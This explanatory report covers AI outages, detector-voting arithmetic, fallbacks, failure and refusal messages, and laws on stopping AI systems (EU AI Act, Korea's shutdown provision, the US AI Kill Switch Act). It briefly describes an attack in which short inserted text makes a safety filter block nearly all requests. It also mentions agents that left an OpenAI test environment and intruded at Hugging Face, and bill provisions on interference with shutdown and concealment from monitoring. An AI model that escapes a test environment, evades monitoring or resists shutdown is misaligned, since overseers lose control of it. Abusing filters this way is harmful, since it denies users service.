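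Two days later, OpenAI had its fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), which put weekly users at 900 million. A fault that reached 1 percent of them would affect nine million people.

Many people keep a second assistant as a backup, but on September 3 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Tiwari (2026) reported in *Global AI Blackout* more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Complaints give only a rough idea of the scale, since most people who lose a service don't report it.

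The companies described different faults, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis.

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Anthropic's largest models as failing for almost three hours. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), an anonymous blog post, says that the smaller Sonnet model kept answering and that many open sessions survived. This is only partly right, because IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) records a 22-minute failure of Sonnet that day. The blog post is more convincing on backups, noting that customers usually cannot find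 out whether two rival assistants rent computers from the same cloud company.

An outage in another company's service can also disable part of an AI product. Anthropic (2026) reported that a fault in Microsoft 365 disrupted Claude's email, calendar and search tools for Microsoft users for more than 24 hours in November. Someone who relied on Claude to check their appointments would have been affected, but someone using it to draft a speech might not have noticed.

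### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

Other protective systems have stopped working services. OpenAI (2026) reported that in June 2026 Codex wrongly rejected requests, returning an error code that normally means a customer has sent too many. According to a notice copied in Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), Anthropic wrongly paused some organizations in October for reaching a spending limit.

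Operators could reduce false stops by making stop mechanisms less sensitive, but the mechanisms would then miss more real problems. Using several detectors can reduce both kinds of error, depending on how many must agree before the product stops.

Suppose an oven has several fire detectors whose errors are independent. Each has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm when there is no fire and a 1 percent chance of missing a real one. If the oven stops when either of two detectors raises an alarm, it misses a fire only when both detectors miss it, which happens in 0.01 percent of fires. But either detector can cause a false stop, so the chance of a false stop nearly doubles. The last two columns of the table assume a million cooking sessions, 1,000 of which involve a fire.

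| Rule for stopping | Chance of a false stop | Chance of a miss | False stops | Fires missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% | 9,990 | 10 |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 19,880 | 0.1 |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 100 | 20 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 298 | 0.3 |

Requiring two out of three detectors to agree before stopping is usually the best choice if the maker can afford the third detector. Compared with stopping when either of two detectors triggers, it prevents about 19,600 false stops but misses 0.2 more fires. The either-of-two rule would be better only if missing a fire were roughly 100,000 times as bad as a false stop.

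The designer also has to decide how the oven counts a broken detector. If it counts as an alarm, either of the other two can stop the oven, and the rate of false stops rises to about 2 percent. If it counts as "no fire", both of the others must detect a fire to stop the oven, and the oven misses about 2 percent of fires. The oven should therefore report the broken detector instead of continuing with two without warning.

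All of these figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent. Three detectors built on the same vision model may all mistake steam for smoke, or all miss a kind of fire that was not in the training data. If they share every error, three detectors are no better than one. If half of each detector's errors come from the shared model and affect all three at once, the two-out-of-three rule gives about 0.5 percent false stops and 0.5 percent misses, 17 times as many as with independent errors.

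Asking one language model the same safety question three times is a weak check, even if the wording changes, because the same error can affect all three answers. A camera, a heat sensor and a smoke sensor make a better combination. Steam on the camera lens does not heat the oven's surroundings, so it should not also affect the heat sensor.

### Is availability a safety property?

Some people argue that availability is a matter of safety. If people rely on a product for something important, they are harmed when it stops, so an operator who stops it over a suspected fault endangers them. On this view, a high availability target protects users as a good fire detector does.

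The argument is sound for a product that keeps a house warm or reads medicine labels to a blind person. It is much weaker for a chatbot that most people use to write emails, since they can write them themselves or wait an hour. An operator therefore has to know what people use the product for and which of them have no other way to do it.

People can also lose the ability to manage without a product. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that neither group could use AI for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The students with the ordinary chatbot had failed to learn a skill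 rather than forgotten one, but an outage would leave them equally stuck.

Experts who use AI may lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in the doctors' workload or patients could explain some of the drop.

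A company can also create reliance by removing the human alternative. If a pharmacy introduces a chatbot for prescription questions and closes its telephone line, customers have nobody to ask when the chatbot is down. The pharmacy might then argue that the chatbot is too important to switch off, although it became that important because the pharmacy closed the line.

Greater availability can increase the total harm from outages. Suppose a product improves from 99 to 99.9 percent availability, which cuts its downtime to a tenth. If the share of users with no alternative rises from 1 to 20 percent because the product now seems dependable, the total hours that users spend without any help double.

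The best reply to the argument from availability is that users' reliance on a product is a reason to provide a fallback rather than keep a faulty system running. People who rely on a product are less likely to check it, so a wrong medicine dose is more dangerous for them than for someone who reads the packet. Reliance therefore increases the harm from running a faulty product as well as the harm from stopping it. A fallback, such as a pharmacist on the telephone, makes stopping less harmful and therefore easier to justify.

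If no fallback exists when a fault occurs, the operator may have to keep a restricted version of the product running. A medication app, for example, might read out the label but not calculate doses. The operator should still treat this as temporary. Perez argues that failure in complex systems such as AI agents should be regarded as normal. If so, an operator that keeps postponing the fallback has no excuse when the next fault occurs.

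Operators should test whether people can use the fallback when an AI product is unavailable. A pharmacy could close its chatbot for an hour on a quiet morning, with notice, and measure how long callers wait. A household could turn off its assistant for a day and find out whether anyone remembers how to set the heating by hand.

### People switch off what interrupts them

The best evidence on unnecessary interruptions comes from older safety products. Mueller and colleagues (2008) ran a randomized trial of smoke alarms in 761 households in Washington State. Households received either ionization alarms, which cooking tends to set off, or photoelectric alarms, which cooking sets off less often. After nine months, 20 percent of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5 percent of the photoelectric ones. Many of the failed alarms had disconnected or missing parts, which suggests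 that people had disabled alarms that bothered them.

Drivers do something similar. Reagan and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, inspected nearly 1,000 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn of a crash ahead or brake to avoid one were on in 93 percent of the vehicles that had them, but systems that warn of drifting out of the lane or steer back into it were on in only 51 percent. Lane systems react to ordinary driving much more often, which may explain the difference, but this was not an experiment and drivers may also have considered them less useful.

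The results of both studies matter for the choice between detectors, although neither study involved a chatbot or an AI agent. The oven that stops when either of two detectors raises an alarm misses 0.01 percent of fires, compared with 0.03 percent under the two-out-of-three rule. If its extra false stops lead one more household in 5,000 to switch the detectors off, that advantage is gone. If they lead one household in 20 to do so, the oven misses about 5 percent of fires, more than a single detector that everyone leaves on would miss.

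A maker can reduce this danger by offering something between full protection and none. For example, a cook searing a steak could silence the smoke sensor for ten minutes, while the heat sensor stayed on. The smoke sensor would then come back on automatically. The maker should also count how many households have disabled each function, since laboratory tests will not reveal this.

### Clear failures, silent failures and refusals

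A silent failure gives users no sign of what has gone wrong. In one incident, OpenAI found that up to 20 percent of ChatGPT page loads showed a blank response, although the model had produced an answer. Misconfigured protection against attacks had blocked some of the files the browser needed to display it. Refreshing the page helped many users, but nothing about a blank response suggests trying that. Someone who had asked about a sensitive subject might have mistaken the blank response for a refusal.

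Scheduled tasks can fail even less visibly. During an outage on November 13, Anthropic warned that some of Claude's scheduled tasks were running more than two hours late and that it had skipped others. A user who expects a message only when a bill is due cannot tell a skipped check from a month without bills. The product should therefore notify the user of every missed check.

Research suggests that people prefer chatbots to admit failure openly. In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2019) had 203 people compare ways a chatbot could respond to a request it had not understood. Participants generally favored replies that offered several options or explained what the chatbot had failed to understand. The alternatives included answering with a best guess without mentioning the problem. The scenarios were imagined, so the study measured preferences and not whether people returned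 to the chatbot.

Admitting uncertainty can also lower trust in a useful way. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly. A company that judges its failure messages by how much users trust the product could therefore remove messages that protect users.

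People dislike flat refusals, but different wording can improve their reactions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This approach suits a question about how a poison works, but a partial answer could mislead someone who asks how much medicine to give a child. Refusing to answer and referring that person to a pharmacist would be safer, even if they liked it less.

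Users can be more tolerant of delays than designers expect. In experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, Buell and Norton (2011) found that people could prefer a longer wait to an instant result if the site showed its work. An AI travel agent that displays "checking the cancellation terms" during a ten-second safety check may therefore annoy people less than one that freezes. The message has to be true, though, because a false one would teach users to trust checks that never happened.

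A good failure message also prevents mistakes. When payments on claude.ai were delayed in November, Anthropic told customers, "There is no need to pay again." During a fault with Apple logins, it told new users that they could sign up with Google or email. Most users need to know what to do next more than they need to know what caused the problem.

### Stops that somebody provokes on purpose

An attacker can also use a stop mechanism to deny people a service. In July 2023, activists protesting against driverless taxis in San Francisco immobilized them by placing a traffic cone on the hood. Each taxi stayed stopped until somebody removed the cone. A thief could use the same method to trap a passenger.

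Safety filters for language models have a similar weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that about 30 characters of harmless-looking text could make one widely used filter block more than 97 percent of a user's requests. An attacker would first need a way to insert the text into the user's prompts, for example through a compromised app. The user would see only that the product refused nearly every request.

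Voting among detectors protects less well against an attacker's false alarms than against random ones. If either of two detectors can stop the product, the attacker has to fool only the easier one. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree makes the attack harder, unless the same trick fools two of them.

Operators can also limit the effect of a deliberately provoked stop. A suspicious document should halt only the task that uses it, not the user's whole account, and one customer's traffic should not cause a whole region to be blocked. A driverless taxi with a cone on its hood should alert remote staff. Operators should avoid switching off a detector in response to repeated false stops, since an attacker may be provoking them for that purpose.

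OpenAI's July outage showed that protection against attacks can cause as much disruption as an attack. After the blank-response incident, OpenAI disabled automatic blocking on the servers that deliver static files to browsers. In July, it asked its supplier for faster, more targeted protection and clearer warnings as traffic approached a limit. It also planned to practice recovering from broad blocks, which would help during a real attack too.

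### The pressure to keep running

An operator that stops its product loses revenue and sees the availability figure on its public status page drop, while the accident that the stop prevented is not recorded anywhere. Contracts with business customers can add to the pressure not to stop if they promise a refund when availability falls below a target. A single nine-hour safety stop would break a promise of 99.9 percent availability for the year.

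Commercial pressure can also lead to too many stops. A company that fears a lawsuit or an embarrassing screenshot may block many harmless requests, because each refusal does it little harm and the inconvenience falls on users. This may most affect people with unusual but legitimate questions, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

An operator can reduce both pressures by leaving safety stops out of the availability target and recording them separately from outages. It then needs someone outside the product team to review a sample of these stops, because managers could otherwise relabel ordinary failures as safety stops. The reviewer should also look at cases where the product kept running despite a warning, because if the company investigates only stops, staff will learn that ignoring an alarm is safer for their careers.

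## Legal duties to provide a stop and a fallback

A company that loses money whenever its product stops may neglect the stop control unless the law requires one. The European Union's requirement is the most detailed, but it covers few consumer products and will not apply to any of them before December 2027. Older laws on machinery and dangerous goods cover some of the rest.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

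The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It divides these requirements mainly between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The company behind a consumer app is usually the provider.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button "or a similar procedure". The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs a button.

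The Act is much weaker on fallbacks. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so they can comply without a fallback if they make the system robust in some other way. The voluntary checklist of 2020 went further by calling for tested fallback plans. Finck (2025) reads the robustness rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and finds legal shortcomings in how the Act expresses this.

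Two further articles cover systems already in use. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk must suspend its use of the system. Perez objects that the deployer judges for itself whether the risk exists, has no independent way to check, and works from the provider's instructions.

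The Act does not treat private users as deployers. A care home that runs an AI health monitor would have to suspend it if there were signs of danger, but a woman who buys the same monitor for her father would not. Fining her for missing a fault would be harsh, but nobody in her father's house has the job of overseeing the monitor, so his safety depends on the provider's stop control and on whether he can use it.

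National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling the system remotely. But Perez points out that no authority can order anyone to press the stop button that Article 14 requires.

### Which consumer products are high-risk

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's guide to this part of the Act, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is that the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before it goes on sale. The second is that the system has a use the Act lists as sensitive, such as assessing job applicants or creditworthiness.

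In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the first test by specifying that a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended only for convenience, automation, user assistance or better performance does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. The table applies these tests to some likely products.

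| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| App that calculates insulin doses | Yes, in most cases | It is a medical device that an outside body assesses |
| AI that shuts off a gas boiler when it detects a leak | Probably | It has a safety function in a regulated gas appliance |
| AI that adjusts the same boiler to save fuel | Probably not | It only improves performance |
| Banking app that scores loan applicants | Yes | Credit scoring is a listed use |
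| Companion app that reads emotions from the user's voice | Yes, in most cases | Emotion recognition from biometric data is a listed use |
| General chatbot or email assistant | Usually not | It has no safety function or listed use |

This test has a weakness because the classification depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose, which has little effect on what happens when the product stops. If the fuel-saving AI turns the boiler off by mistake during a hard frost, the residents are in as much danger as if a safety component had failed.

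A provider's wording also matters for general-purpose products. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's draft guidance calls for providers of agent platforms to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or meet the high-risk requirements. This gives providers a reason to forbid such uses whether or not customers comply. The draft is stricter for AI in regulated products, because a realistic way of failing can make the system high-risk whatever its stated purpose. On that reading, the fuel-saving AI might be high-risk after all.

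Most chatbots therefore need no stop control under Article 14. The Commission can still require the developer of the model behind a chatbot to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power could remove a dangerous model from the market, but it does not help a user stop an agent that is deleting email.

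### The new dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enacted it, took effect six days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the rules now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for some existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

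Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The late standards are a fairly strong reason to delay the stop requirement, because the Act does not define a safe state and providers would otherwise have to guess what an inspector will accept. But until August 2028, a company selling the boiler cut-off in the table needs to meet only the older rules for gas appliances.

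### Machinery law and product recalls

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to replace an older directive in January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. Its rules for halting and resetting these machines closely match those in ISO 13850. The Regulation exempts hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the danger.

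It also requires mobile machines that work without a driver to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance and alerts them to danger. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the function is inactive. The machine must therefore stop if supervision is lost, which suits a robot lawnmower but would be dangerous for a machine that cannot safely halt where it is.

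The Regulation excludes ordinary household electrical appliances, such as ovens and vacuum cleaners, which have their own electrical safety rules. The assistant in Perez's scenario, which lets an oven overheat, would probably count as a convenience under the AI Act too. If so, neither law would require a stop that the child in the kitchen could use. The Omnibus also amended the Machinery Regulation, so the maker of a home robot has to read the two laws together.

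Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer that believes a product it has sold is dangerous must correct the problem, warn customers and, if necessary, recall the product. In a recall, it must normally offer owners a choice of at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or refund. The recall notice may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". These rules clearly cover a heated bed, but it is less certain how far they apply to a chatbot sold without a device.

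In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report potentially serious product hazards within 24 hours of learning of them. After a hearing, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a product and to repair it, replace it or refund its buyers. The commission can also ask a court to act against an imminent danger. Companies usually agree to a recall before the commission issues an order. Other agencies handle medical devices and vehicles, including driverless taxis.

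A recall works more slowly than a stop control. Recalling a faulty oven can prevent future house fires, but someone still has to turn off an oven that is already smoking.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez examined 40 statutes, standards, international agreements, company policies and other instruments to find out how far AI law deals with stopping. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible.

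| Law | Who stops the system or service | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, deployer or human overseer, while authorities can remove it from the market | A breach of the Act or a risk |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The provider, or regulators who suspend the service | Illegal content, or a serious violation |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | The provider, or regulators who order it to stop | A major security threat, or a serious violation |
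| Korea's informatization law | The developer, provider or user, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's AI law | The company, on a minister's order | A violation found by an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law | The developer or provider, which an agency can also order to act | A serious incident |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a customer's license, and the customer must stop using the system | The customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI content |

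Of these, only the EU's Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

The fraction depends on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the 40 instruments are US state laws on companion chatbots, which require referrals to crisis services but not a stop. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28. He also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and his list contains no machinery law. The survey therefore understates the legal protection for someone who buys a robot lawnmower, but it is more accurate for someone who uses an email agent.

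More importantly, Perez finds that none of the seven fully settles how a stop should work. An agent can be stopped at the model, its tool connections, the servers that run the model or the agent program, the processors, or the power supply. Different companies control these points, and no law requires them to act together. The AI Act specifies whom companies must inform and in what order, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

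Suppose a complete stop needs five companies to act, and each does so in time in 95 percent of emergencies. If their failures are independent, all five act in time in only 77 percent of emergencies. The figure would be lower if any company waited for another to go first.

The laws also contain few rules on evidence and restarting. China's 2026 rules require the provider to store records when it stops a service over a security threat, but no law in the survey lists what to preserve when someone halts an agent. None specifies who may approve a restart or what evidence they need.

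Voluntary commitments do not fill these gaps. According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying the development or release of a model but not for halting one that is already running.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korean law has had an explicit emergency-shutdown provision since 2020. If people face imminent harm to life or body, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user of "intelligent information technology" to activate a shutdown. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

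This trigger is better than most because a public official can act on danger without first showing that the company broke a rule. But the law does not require companies to build the shutdown that an agency may ask them to use, and the science minister can only publish and recommend protective measures. An agency could therefore lawfully request a shutdown that nobody has the technical means to carry out.

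Perez also doubts that the system would cope with a real emergency, because no central agency is responsible for preparing to use the power they all have. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only as a subject for research funding.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require companies to build a stop mechanism. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It went to a House subcommittee, and Congress had not passed it as of early October.

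The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the technology and makes it available to others. This would include the largest chatbot companies but probably not the maker of a small companion app or an oven. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

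The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown, loss of control, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

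The bill improves on existing law by requiring both preservation and confirmation, but it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. It also requires an incident to have already occurred. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only for the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have ready, although a supporter quoted in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe.

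The bill might not have covered the withdrawal of Fable 5 or the intrusion at Hugging Face, although Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. In the Fable case, officials feared that people would misuse the model, and nobody had shown that it had escaped control or caused harm on the scale the bill requires. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an OpenAI test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but it would be better to settle that question before an emergency.

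A shutdown would also affect every product that relies on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern about business continuity. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not guarantee a fallback for people who use a medicine app built on the model.

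### Should the law name a stop button?

Supporters of laws that explicitly name a stop button or kill switch argue that such laws force companies to build one. Without such a requirement, a company can discover during an emergency that it has no way to halt its product. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the US bill, says no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares such controls to brakes, which let cars go faster.

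Perez's incident data partly support these duties, since missing technology was the more common obstacle in cases involving agents or physical harm. For products of that kind, a requirement to build a stop addresses that obstacle, and inspectors can test whether the control works.

Critics say the AI Act requires a way to halt a system without specifying who may order a halt, on what evidence, or who is responsible if the halt comes too late or does harm. A company can comply even if each employee assumes someone else will make the decision.

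A second criticism is that the people who are supposed to use the control may trust the machine when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or override it when it is right. Their attention also fades when they watch a system that rarely needs intervention. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform. Other legal scholars warn that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

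The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness does little to help someone watching hundreds of correct decisions an hour. A machine that stops itself and then calls a person would often be safer. Perez notes that some aircraft already have systems that can overrule the crew.

This criticism applies most strongly to people who monitor a screen all day. Someone who sees smoke coming from an oven does not need hours of concentration or special knowledge to turn it off. The critics' points also support adding to the stop requirement rather than removing it. A law could require a way to stop the product, specify who must use it and when, and require an automatic stop where people are too slow.

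### Perez's proposals and the objections to them

Perez would require every company that controls part of an agent to maintain a way to stop that part and to use it when ordered. Before launch, these companies would agree on a binding plan for how to stop together. An agency could order cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to interrupt specific activity if serious harm was imminent. Stop commands sent from elsewhere would need authentication.

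More stop points also give attackers more targets, and authentication can fail. Using the emergency power to cut off a cloud provider could disrupt thousands of unrelated products. Perez wants orders to be narrow, temporary and open to prompt review. Those limits would help, but a family that relies on a disabled product cannot wait for a court to review the order.

A national law also cannot easily bind companies in other countries. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, internet companies and security firms organized a voluntary response, but a participant recalled that they could not force anyone to act. Perez considers it precarious to rely on such cooperation, and his binding plan would solve the problem only where a government can enforce it.

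A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider first and the authority afterward. Perez also proposes that deployers inform both at once, so that authorities learn of problems sooner. The authority would have to evaluate credible warnings and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. More reports would mean more false alarms, and an agency without enough experts might meet its deadlines by dismissing reports. The proposal therefore depends on governments paying for experts to assess the evidence.

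Another group of proposals assumes that some stops will fail. Makers of physical equipment that an AI agent controls would have to fit a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present could use without a login. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to defend for household products, because the switch costs little and is useful whatever turned the equipment on. That reasoning holds even for a manufacturer that might object that it never intended its oven to work with an AI agent.

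Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to keep a minimum level of service running when their AI stops. The law could require a delay before certain actions, such as transferring money or deleting files, become final. Perez accepts that a delay can be dangerous and would allow exceptions. Holding every payment for a day, for instance, could leave someone unable to buy medicine, so lawmakers would have to set the delay separately for each kind of action.
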